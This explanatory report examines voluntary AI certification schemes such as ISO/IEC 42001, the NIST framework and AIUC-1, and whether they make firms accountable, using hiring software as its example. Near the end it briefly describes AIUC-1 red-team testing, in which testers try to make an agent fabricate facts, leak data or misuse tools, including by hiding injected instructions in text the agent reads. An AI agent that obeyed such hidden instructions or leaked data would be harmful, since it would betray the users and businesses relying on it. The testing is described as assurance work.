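# Voluntary certification and technical standards for AI: how they work and whether they improve accountability

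## What are AI standards, trust frameworks and certificates, and what would make them a source of accountability?

In voluntary AI certification, a company pays an outside body to check some part of its AI work against a published standard and, if the work meets the standard, to confirm this in writing. No law requires the company to take part. Both companies that build AI systems and companies that only use them can apply. The practice and most of its vocabulary come from older fields such as quality control, environmental management and information security.

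For example, Eightfold AI, a California company, sells tools that rank job candidates for large employers. In August 2025 it announced that it had obtained a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI (Eightfold AI, 2025). The announcement listed controls for risk management, data governance, human oversight and incident response. Near the end, it said that the certificate "is not a product‑level or model‑specific certification".

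Five months later two job applicants sued the company. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) allege that Eightfold uses hidden AI to collect often inaccurate information about applicants and to score them from 0 to 5. They also allege that applicants had no opportunity to correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026 it pressed the court to dismiss them, arguing that it is a software company and not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

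The case involves the relevant parties: a firm, the employers who buy from it, and the applicants, who are scored by its software but had no part in choosing it. The lawsuit does not prove anything about the certificate, and its claims are not refuted by the firm having one.

### The basic terms

A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Even a voluntary standard can have legal effects, as harmonised standards do under EU law. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself (policies, roles, risk assessment, review). It sets no minimum for how well the organisation's product performs.

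A trust framework is looser than a standard. It is an organised set of principles and practices for trustworthy AI that an organisation can adopt with or without an outside check. One example is the Principles for Trustworthy AI in Recruiting and Hiring, from BBB National Programs, an American non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes. *Market Development* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, refers to these principles and their accompanying certification protocols.

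Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The field's official vocabulary, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts these procedures by who carries them out. If Eightfold checks itself, the assessment is first-party, even if a consultant does the work under Eightfold's control. If an employer inspects Eightfold as a supplier, the assessment is second-party. A third-party assessor is independent of the firm and has no interest as a user in what is being assessed.

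An audit means gathering information and judging it against the requirements. A firm that vouches for its own compliance issues a declaration. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that the firm, process or product meets the stated requirements. The organisation that carries out the audit and issues the certificate is called the certification body. Accreditation is confirmation by an accreditation body that the certification body is competent and impartial.

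A label, or seal, is a mark that tells buyers or users that a system has a certificate. People easily confuse labels with certificates, and the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are meant to prevent this. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certification bodies, sets out those rules clause by clause. Each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the certified firm may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

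### Who pays whom, and who sees what

Six parties stand in a chain from the text of the standard to the person with a job application.

| Party | Part in the hiring example | Source of its money | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Publishes the requirements | Sales of standards, dues from national members | Nothing about the individual firm |
| Certified firm | Builds and sells the ranking software | Employers | Its own records and the full audit report |
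| Certification body | Audits the firm and issues the certificate | The certified firm | A sample of the firm's records, staff and activities |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the certification body | Fees from certification bodies | The certification body's work, including client files where contracts allow |
| Buyer | Uses the rankings to fill jobs | Its own business | The certificate, and whatever else the firm agrees to share |
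| Affected person | Applies for the job | Receives nothing from the chain | Basic facts about the certificate, on request |

ISO's initials appear on the certificate, but ISO performs no certification and does not let certified firms use its logo. Certification bodies can operate without accreditation. ISO advises checking whether a body is accredited, though it cautions that one without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. Anyone can look up accredited certificates in an international database called CertSearch.

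Firms pay the organisations that assess them. ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, treats this as common knowledge in the trade and describes paying clients as a potential threat to impartiality, especially when a certification body depends on one important client. The applicant pays no one in the chain and so has no contract to invoke.

Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, anyone may ask a certification body whether a given certificate is valid, which firm holds it, where the firm is, and which standard and activities it covers. In exceptional cases, the firm can have some of this information restricted, for example for security reasons. Everything else is confidential unless the firm makes it public or the certification body has told the firm in advance that it will publish it. The audit report, which records where the firm fell short of the standard, goes to the firm, and the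 certification body generally needs the firm's written consent before showing it to an outsider. An employer who wants to read the report must therefore ask Eightfold, as must an applicant, who has much less leverage.

Auditors may not see everything. Before the audit, the firm may report that some material, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to hand over. The certification body then has to decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the parties agree on access.

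Some firms publish more than they must. Fountain (2026), another seller of hiring software, named its certification body and described the scope of its certificate, which includes an "AI Recruiter" that screens and evaluates candidates. A buyer can learn from this that the audit covered the management of that product, but not how well the product screens candidates.

### Four things a scheme can assess

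Schemes that use the same word, certification, may examine quite different objects. The differences matter more than the wording on the certificate.

A scheme can assess the organisation. An auditor assessing a company that sells ranking software would check whether someone is responsible for the risks of the rankings, whether management reviews those risks, and whether employees follow the company's own policies.

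It can instead assess a process by following how one system was developed. For a hiring model, this means checking which past hiring records the developers trained it on, who looked for errors in those records, and what tests the model had to pass before release. This overlaps somewhat with a management audit, which samples such processes as evidence about the organisation.

Assessing the product's measured performance means testing the software itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) cites the four-fifths rule, from American employment practice, as a score used in AI audits. The rule compares the rates at which different groups pass a selection step. Suppose the software advances 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the tool needs a closer look, although the ratio alone does not establish discrimination. ENERGY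 STAR, the American efficiency label for appliances and other products, belongs in this category because a product must meet strict performance requirements to earn it.

Outcomes after deployment are harder to assess, including whom employers interviewed, which suitable people the software screened out, and how errors came to light. A test before release can miss all of this, because employers choose their own cut-off scores and real applicants differ from test data. For this reason, the burden of showing that a system works should last as long as the system does, as NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) argues. ISO's definition of verification covers such checks. It means confirming that a claim is truthful, and the claim may concern past events, such as a firm's selection rates last year.

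Passing one of these does not mean passing the others, since a well-run company can still release a poor model. A management certificate is indirect evidence about a product, because a company that doesn't routinely measure selection rates is unlikely to discover the ratio of 0.7. Determining how strong that evidence is requires studying what certified firms do. Loose definitions can obscure this distinction. NTIA quotes one in which an independent body states that "a system" has met set criteria, and a reader relying on it would mistake Eightfold's certificate for a verdict on the ranking software.

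### What accountability means

Publicity about AI often uses the word accountability, usually as praise. Greenhouse (2026), a third hiring-software firm, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the phrase "Responsible AI you can trust" and described its AI systems as governed with accountability and fairness. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue, a good quality attributed to an organisation. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can hold the organisation to account. An organisation can advertise itself as accountable even if no such arrangement exists.

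In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

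Each part of the definition excludes something that is often called accountability. Publishing a report to the world at large is transparency, which Bovens regards as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because no particular forum has to examine the report. Consulting people beforehand is participation, since accountability concerns past conduct. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include consequences, and some would require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from providing information without any commitment. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

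The definition can cover voluntary schemes, since Bovens accepts that an actor can impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit. Kun, who applies the same idea to AI, treats the last step as essential, writing that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." He compares AI with Wi-Fi equipment, whose makers submit to compatibility testing because customers will not buy devices that fail to connect, and with cars, which must be inspected by law. He thinks neither market pressure nor law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

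Four questions turn this account into a test for any standard, framework or certificate:

- Who may ask the firm to explain itself?
- What must the firm show them?
- Who judges the answer?
- What follows if the answer is bad?

Whether an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates accountability depends on whose position one considers. Between the firm and its certification body, it does create accountability in Bovens's sense. Under the rules in NABCB's checklist, the certification body can demand access to records and staff, and people other than the auditors make the certification decision. Serious or persistent failure leads to suspension or a narrower scope, and to withdrawal if the firm does not fix the problem. The penalty is weak, however, because the firm loses only a certificate it never had to obtain. The firm can also request a suspension itself.

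An employer can question the firm before signing a contract and take its business elsewhere, but it sees the audit findings only if the firm agrees.

Certification offers a rejected applicant little accountability. The applicant may learn the certificate's status and complain to the certification body, which must look into complaints about its certified clients and have someone with no earlier involvement make or approve the decision. But the body examines the effectiveness of the firm's management system. The rules call for any appropriate correction but do not entitle the applicant to a new score. The certification body, the firm and the complainant decide together whether to make the outcome public.

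### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the confidence people feel in a system or firm, and it shows in how readily they rely on it. A system is trustworthy if it merits that confidence, given how it performs and how its makers behave. Surveys can measure trust, but showing that a system is trustworthy takes evidence about the system and the firm.

Suppose two tools for ranking job applicants have the same management certificate, but one reliably finds suitable candidates and the other often rejects them. If the certificate leads employers to rely more on both tools, a survey will show that average trust has risen. Applicants screened by the better tool may benefit, but those screened by the worse one will lose out more often than before because fewer recruiters will question its rankings. Average trust doesn't reflect this difference, so it is more useful to measure whether the certificate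 helps employers tell the tools apart and trust the better one more and the worse one less.

NTIA hopes that certification will close information gaps and so build a market for trustworthy AI, which depends on certificates helping buyers tell more trustworthy systems from less trustworthy ones. A label based on measured performance can do this directly, at least for the quality measured. A management certificate distinguishes firms by how they organise their work and does not contain evidence about how good the software is. If an employer reads it as a grade for the software and stops asking the vendor for test results, the certificate can even reduce accountability.

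## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate certify, and how is it issued?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is a certification body's statement that a firm has a working management system for its AI, within a stated scope. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published the standard in 2023. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), reproduces the text unchanged. European countries adopted it in 2026, as iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) records for Slovenia. Adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act, for which European bodies have drafted a separate quality-management standard.

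### The seven clauses

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the order ISO uses for all its recent management-system standards: plan the work, do it, check it, and correct what went wrong.

Under Clause 4 (context), the firm must identify its role, the laws that apply to it, and its interested parties. Interested parties include anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are, such as a rejected job applicant. However, the firm decides which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements its management system will address. It then sets and documents the system's scope. The scope can be a single product line, in which case "organization" and "top management" refer only to that part of the company and the people who run it.

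Under clause 5 (leadership), top management must issue an AI policy, provide resources, and give someone the responsibility and authority to report on how the system is performing. The policy must commit the organization to meeting applicable requirements, including legal ones. Clause 6 (planning) covers risks, impacts and objectives, and contains most of the standard's substance. Clause 7 (support) covers staff competence, communication and document control.

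Clause 8 (operation) requires the firm to carry out what it planned and keep the results. Under clause 9 (evaluation), the firm monitors its performance and audits itself at planned intervals, and top management reviews the findings. Under clause 10 (improvement), a firm that discovers it has not met a requirement must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

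The standard sets no minimum for a product's performance, so the firm sets its own objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable", and its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which the firm carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so effectiveness is measured against the firm's own plan.

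### Risk assessment and impact assessment

The standard requires two kinds of assessment that are easy to confuse. The first, an AI risk assessment, starts from the firm's objectives and identifies what could help the firm meet them or prevent it from doing so. For each risk, the firm estimates the consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, judges the likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its risk criteria. It then chooses a treatment, such as more testing or a warning to customers. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

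In an AI system impact assessment, the firm must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, and must take the results into account in its risk assessment. The standard's guidance suggests considering effects on a person's "legal position or life opportunities", which covers a tool that ranks job applicants. It also mentions the needs of particular groups, including workers, elderly people and people with impairments. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), explains how to carry out these assessments.

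The firm must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are expected. It must keep the results but need not publish them. The standard allows the firm to share an impact assessment with interested parties "where appropriate", and the firm decides who those parties are. An applicant may therefore never see an assessment that discusses their prospects.

### The controls, and the right to leave some out

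A control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a test before release or a rule about who may approve a release. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups.

| Group | Number of controls | What they could mean for a seller of ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written AI policy, with regular reviews |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Assigned roles, and a process for reporting concerns |
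| Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computers and people behind the model |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Documented effects on applicants and on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Specifications, tests, release conditions, monitoring and event logs |
| Data | 5 | Origin, quality and preparation of past hiring records |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Instructions for employers, and a way for outsiders to report harm |
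| Use of AI | 3 | Checks that people use the tool as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | A division of responsibilities between the vendor, its suppliers and employers |

A firm doesn't have to use all 38 controls in Annex A. It first decides which controls its risks call for, then compares them with the annex to check that it hasn't missed a necessary one. It can also design its own controls. The firm then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and left out. It may leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, or if no outside requirement demands it. For example, an employer that buys all its AI could argue that several of the development controls don't apply to it.

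Two firms with the same certificate can therefore operate different sets of controls, and a buyer can ask for the statement of applicability to see which ones. Exclusions can also matter to outsiders. One control requires the firm to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts, and the guidance gives unfairness as an example. A vendor that deals only with employers might exclude this control on the grounds that it doesn't need to hear from job applicants. The auditor would have to judge whether that justification holds, given that the vendor's own impact assessment should have identified applicants as the people most affected.

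The controls also differ in strictness. For data quality, the firm must set requirements and make sure that its data meet them. For testing, it must define and document its measures and specify criteria for their use. Annex B adds guidance, including advice to record known bias in the data and to adjust the data and model until performance and fairness are "acceptable for the use case". In one example, a firm can choose the F1 score as its metric and set the value it expects. The F1 score combines the share of the cases a classifier picks out that are correct with the share of all correct cases that it finds. The standard contains no recommended value, and firms need not explain why they set aside any of the guidance in Annex B.

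### From application to certificate

The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems. The International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American accreditation body, summarises the procedure in its slides *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021).

The firm first applies for a certificate with a particular scope. It describes its sites, processes, staff and legal obligations, and discloses any outsourced work and any consultants who helped build the management system. The certification body can decline the application. If it accepts, the two sign a legally enforceable contract, but the certification body must keep authority over the certification decision, according to NABCB's checklist. The certification body then works out how long the audit should take, based on factors including the firm's size, its complexity and the risks of its products.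 It tells the firm who the auditors will be, and the firm can object to them for a valid reason.

Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors read the firm's policies and procedures and check the proposed scope and whether the firm has been planning and carrying out its internal audits and management reviews. They point out weaknesses that would count against the firm later. The firm gets time to fix them, and if it has a lot to change, the auditors may repeat part or all of stage 1.

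Stage 2 takes place at the firm's sites and tests whether the management system works in practice. Auditors interview staff, watch activities and examine records. At a company that sells ranking software, they might ask a product manager how the last release was approved, then check the paperwork for that release and several others. They see only a sample, and their report must include a disclaimer to that effect. They also consider whether the management system enables the firm to meet its legal duties, but the rules expressly distinguish this from a legal compliance audit, and the auditors do not determine whether the firm has broken the law.

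If the firm falls short of a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, naming the requirement and the evidence. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Auditors may not suggest the cause or the solution, because they would later be judging their own advice. The firm has to analyse the cause itself and propose a correction, which repairs the fault, and a corrective action, which is meant to stop it recurring.

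People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Before they can grant it, the firm must have resolved every major nonconformity. For minor ones, the firm needs only a plan to fix them, so it can be certified while some known faults remain. If the certification body cannot verify within six months after the end of stage 2 that a major nonconformity has been resolved, it must repeat stage 2.

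The certification decision starts a three-year cycle. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first must come within 12 months of the decision. These audits are narrower than the original one, but they always cover the firm's internal audits, complaint handling, any changes, correction of earlier faults, and use of the certification mark. Between audits, the certification body may review what the firm says about itself on its website and in advertising. It can also make short-notice or unannounced visits, for instance to investigate a complaint. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole system, and the firm must resolve any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires.

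### A biased product that passes and a fair one that does not

Consider two invented companies, Alder and Birch, that both sell software for ranking job applicants and both apply for a certificate.

Alder's software advances women at 0.7 times the rate of men, which falls short of the four-fifths rule. Alder knows this from its quarterly tests. Its impact assessment describes the likely effect on women, but under its risk criteria any ratio above 0.65 is acceptable. To treat the risk, Alder mentions the difference in its instructions to employers and sets up an address for complaints. The head of product signs the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

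The auditors find the assessment, the quarterly results and the signature, and staff describe the process as the documents do. The auditors will probably ask how Alder took discrimination law into account, and a demanding team might ask Alder to justify 0.65. The guidance advises basing acceptable values on expert recommendations and on what interested parties expect, compared with existing practice without AI. But this advice is not mandatory, and neither the clauses nor the controls set a limit that 0.7 would breach. If Alder can show that it considered its legal duties, it can pass while its software continues to advance women at the lower rate.

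Birch has the better product, which advances 50 of every 100 men and 48 of every 100 women, a ratio of 0.96. Its procedure treats every retraining of the model as a significant change that requires a new impact assessment. The auditors pick four retrained versions from the release log and find that developers released three of them without an assessment. This breaks both Birch's procedure and clause 8, and three cases out of four look like a pattern, so the auditors record a major nonconformity. The good test results do not change this finding, because nobody at Birch had assessed how those versions could affect applicants before releasing them.

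Birch carries out the missing assessments as a correction. It then discovers that its release checklist did not include them, so as corrective action it changes the checklist to require an assessment before any version is released. Once the certification body has verified both steps, Birch can receive its certificate too.

An employer comparing the two certificates would see no difference. Birch's audit was useful, because a company that retrains without checking for bias might well release a biased version next time. The audit of Alder left a known, documented bias unchanged.

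### Who checks the certification body

ISO/IEC 17021-1 was written for every kind of management system, from food safety to information security. Knowing how to audit a factory's quality records does not prepare an auditor to question a data scientist. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), therefore adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI, the British national standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for its personnel.

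The additions in the final draft of January 2025 (ISO, 2025) require a certification body to define what its people need to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. It must do this for each technical area, which might be a field such as image recognition, an application such as fraud detection, or both. Because one person may not have all the necessary skills, the draft allows a team to combine them.

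The draft also bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection. The body may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information. The draft also requires it to have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This must cover damage from organisational failings under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability.

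According to the introduction to the published text, ISO (2025), a scheme that certifies AI products can also take a firm's management certificate into account to avoid testing the same thing twice. The management audit would then be one part of the product certification, which would still need evidence about the product.

Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certification bodies follow these rules. They accredit each body for particular standards. For instance, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, an American certification body, authorised it to certify information security systems to ISO/IEC 27001. Schellman needed a separate accreditation for AI. According to its *ISO Certificate Directory*, Schellman was the first body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer should therefore check that the certification body's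 accreditation covers the standard on the certificate.

Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work through an international organisation. Since January 2026 this has been Global ACI, which replaced IAF and ILAC, according to the *ISO 27001* guide by the compliance firm Bright Defense. Global ACI sets the deadline for accredited bodies to adopt a revised standard. When ISO changed the rules for bodies that certify individual people, Global ACI allowed 36 months. IAS (2026) told the bodies it accredits that they must comply to keep their accreditation, a pressure that unaccredited certification bodies do not face.

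Accreditation adds confidence that the auditors were competent and followed the procedure. It does not mean that a second organisation has audited Alder or Birch, and if the procedure allows Alder to pass, accreditation will not change the result.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

Several of the largest AI companies hold certificates. Their own pages show how much the scope varies.

| Firm | What the firm's pages give as covered | Certification body | Accreditation body |
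|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | Mastermind | IAS |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Mastermind | IAS |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Its AI management process, for a list of services on the certificate | Schellman | ANAB |
| Anthropic | Its "AI management system" | Schellman | ANAB |

Microsoft names the office assistants that its auditors cover and offers both the certificate and the audit report on its Service Trust Portal. The rules do not require it to share the report, which lets buyers read what the auditors found. A Microsoft page on the Azure certificate calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", a common mistake, since ISO does not accredit anyone. IAS accredited Mastermind, as Microsoft (2025) correctly stated when it announced the Copilot certificate.

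AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* warn customers that they do not become certified "by association". If Alder runs its ranking software on certified AWS services, AWS's certificate covers Amazon's management of those services but not Alder's use of them. AWS suggests that its certificate may make a customer's own certification easier, which is plausible because the customer must also show that it controls its suppliers.

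Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, describing it as "independent validation" of its framework for managing AI risks. The announcement lists rigorous testing among the key elements but doesn't state the certificate's scope, instead referring readers to the certificate in its Trust Center. A separate Anthropic help article lists the certificate for commercial products such as Claude for Work and directs users of the consumer versions elsewhere. Outside registers may not state the scope either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the standard and gives a date, but no scope.

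Anthropic's certificate and Microsoft's certificate for Copilot were both issued before July 2025, when the AI-specific rules for certification bodies came out. Drafts were already circulating, so the auditors may have followed similar rules, but they had no final version to comply with. The certification bodies can apply the final rules in surveillance and recertification audits.

Not every leading company advertises a certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists three security and privacy audit programmes for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001.

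The total number of certificates is uncertain. A vendor has put it at about 350 for mid-2026, but that is an estimate, not a count. Public directories such as Schellman's are mainly useful for checking a particular firm, and each certification body's directory covers only its own clients. Anyone doing a proper count would also have to decide whether to count certificates or companies, and whether to include any certificates issued by bodies without accreditation, which may exist. Certificates outnumber certified companies, since Microsoft alone has certificates for at least two groups of products.

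### How it compares with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as two much better-known standards, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The same general rulebook governs audits of all three. A firm that already holds one of the older certificates can extend its existing internal audits and management reviews to AI, and the standard encourages this.

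The closest model is ISO/IEC 27001, which also has an annex of controls and a statement of applicability. Its annex is longer, with 93 controls, many of them familiar technical safeguards. ISO 9001 has no list of controls and requires the firm to understand what its customers need and deliver it consistently, without prescribing how good the product must be.

The main difference is whose interests are at stake. Under ISO 9001, the person who suffers from poor quality is usually the customer, who can complain or stop buying. A security breach harms the people whose data leak, but it also harms the firm, which has its own reasons to prevent one. With ranking software, the employer may be satisfied while qualified applicants lose out without knowing why. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this by requiring an impact assessment, in which the firm must consider people who are not its customers, but it gives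 those people no part in deciding what impact is acceptable. The guidance advises consulting experts and users "where necessary", and a firm can follow it without speaking to any applicants.

### Is it only paperwork?

One objection is that the certificate rewards firms for producing documents. The standard's text partly supports this, since many of its controls require the firm to "define and document" something. Alder could satisfy the auditors by keeping good records of a bias it had decided to accept. Marketing makes the problem worse by overstating what an audit shows. Anaplan, which sells business planning software, tells customers that an independently audited system "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability. An audit of this kind can show only that the firm has processes behind those commitments and that the processes the auditors sampled were in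 use.

Auditors have to interview people and observe work, and Birch failed because its practice differed from its documents. The objection therefore goes too far if it means that auditors look only at documents. A stronger reply is that anyone who later wants to hold a firm to account will depend on assigned roles and records. The standard makes a modest version of this claim, that a conforming firm "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability".

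Suppose a rejected applicant takes Alder to court two years after it was certified. The test results show that Alder knew about the ratio of 0.7, and the treatment plan shows who accepted it and why. The event logs, which the controls require at least while the system is in use, may show when the software assessed this applicant. If a competitor had never measured anything or put anyone in charge, it might be impossible to establish what it knew or who was responsible. Alder's records did not protect the women who applied, but they would make it much harder for Alder to deny that it had accepted the ratio.

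The reply depends on someone obtaining the records. The certificate gives the applicant no right to them, and the firm largely decides how long to keep them, subject to any legal minimum. A court or regulator with the power to demand documents can obtain them, as can a large customer that has negotiated access. The certification body must also keep its own audit reports and records of corrections and complaints. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to keep them for the current certification cycle plus one full cycle, normally at least three years. Those files would show what the auditors knew about Alder when they approved it.

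## How do the other frameworks and schemes work, and which of them test the AI system itself?

An auditor can certify Alder under ISO/IEC 42001 without running its ranking software. Some other schemes test the software, though in one the firm runs the tests itself. Others cover only the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. The best-known American framework involves no outside check.

### The NIST framework

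The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework for any sector and any use of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, produced it as directed by a 2020 law. The framework describes a trustworthy system as one that works reliably, avoids causing harm, withstands attacks and failures, and protects privacy. People should also be able to understand the system's results and know who answers for them, and its makers should keep harmful bias under control.

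The framework has four core functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the policies, roles and habits through which an organisation handles AI risk, and it applies to everything the organisation does with AI. The other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. Map means establishing the system's context and the risks that come with it, measure means analysing those risks, and manage means deciding which matter most and acting on them. An anonymous online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories under the four functions. A separate playbook helps firms put the functions into practice.

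If Alder adopted the framework, its work under the govern function would include deciding who may accept a risk to job applicants. Under map, it would record that employers use the rankings to choose whom to interview, and that women could lose out. Under measure, it would calculate the ratio of 0.7. Under manage, it would choose a response, such as retraining the model or taking it off the market. The measure function therefore involves testing the product, but Alder does the testing and does not have to show the result to anyone outside the company. NIST expects organisations to apply the framework "in varying degrees and capacities".

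A profile adapts the framework to one technology or setting. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024, covering 12 risks. They include confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false, and the release of information that could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, a first step towards guidance for infrastructure operators.

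NIST does not offer firms a certificate for following its framework. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes the framework in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* as guidance with no direct certification path. A company that advertises itself as "aligned with NIST" is therefore making a first-party declaration, unless it has hired someone else to check. A customer can write the framework into a contract, and some laws reward firms that use it, but the framework itself gives nobody a right to question the firm.

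Firms also need to say which version they mean, because NIST was still revising version 1.0 of its framework in August 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The instruction does not mention bias as such, so how the new text treats bias will matter to any company that measures selection rates.

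### AI Verify and IEEE CertifAIEd

In 2022, Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched AI Verify, a software toolkit that firms use to test their own models. It released the toolkit as open source in 2023. Firms run it on their own computers, so they don't have to share their models with anyone. The technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. Firms also answer questions about their processes and attach documents as evidence. Together, the tests and questions address 11 principles of AI governance.

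The original toolkit works on conventional models that sort or predict from tables and images, which could include Alder's ranking model. Another tool, Moonshot, tests large language models. Both produce a report with no pass mark. The toolkit could show Alder that its model treats men and women differently, but it would not fail the model. Alder would decide how often to repeat the tests and whether to show anyone the report. The tests do not amount to certification because no independent body has to confirm the results.

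In 2025 Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations already using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested whole applications in their real settings. These applications can fail in ways that the underlying language model does not. The pilot produced a report on its lessons but no certificates, and it carried no penalty for a poor result.

Those lessons help explain why product testing is harder to standardise than a management audit. The testers first had to work out with each organisation which failures mattered in its setting. Suitable test data rarely existed, so they often had to create it. Checking final answers alone could miss errors in the steps that led to them. The testers could use another AI model to grade the answers, but people had to check its grading. A general standard can require a firm to test its application, but it cannot supply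 the right test cases for both a hospital that summarises medical reports and a bank that answers customers' questions.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards, awards its CertifAIEd mark to products. Assessors authorised by the IEEE examine an AI system against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and the system receives the mark only if it meets them. The assessors rely heavily on the developer's evidence, so a buyer still needs to ask which tests were run and who ran them. The IEEE also uses the CertifAIEd name for a credential for individual professionals, which does not certify the products they work on.

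### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which are software that takes actions as well as answering questions. A customer-service agent, for example, might look up an order, pay a refund and email the customer without a person approving any of these steps. The standard belongs to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Mindgard sells AI security testing and recommends its own product on the same page.

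The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The last area includes safeguards against using the agent to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons of mass destruction. Certificates usually cover particular products rather than the whole company, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin is a customer-service agent made by Intercom, which holds a certificate.

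Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC authorised, describes the procedure in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). After the vendor and AIUC agree which agent to assess, AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and help the vendor fill the gaps. AIUC then tests the agent by trying to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or produce harmful content. It also attempts prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Finally, the auditor assesses the evidence against the standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, adds in *AIUC-1 Certification Services* that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Fin says the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks.

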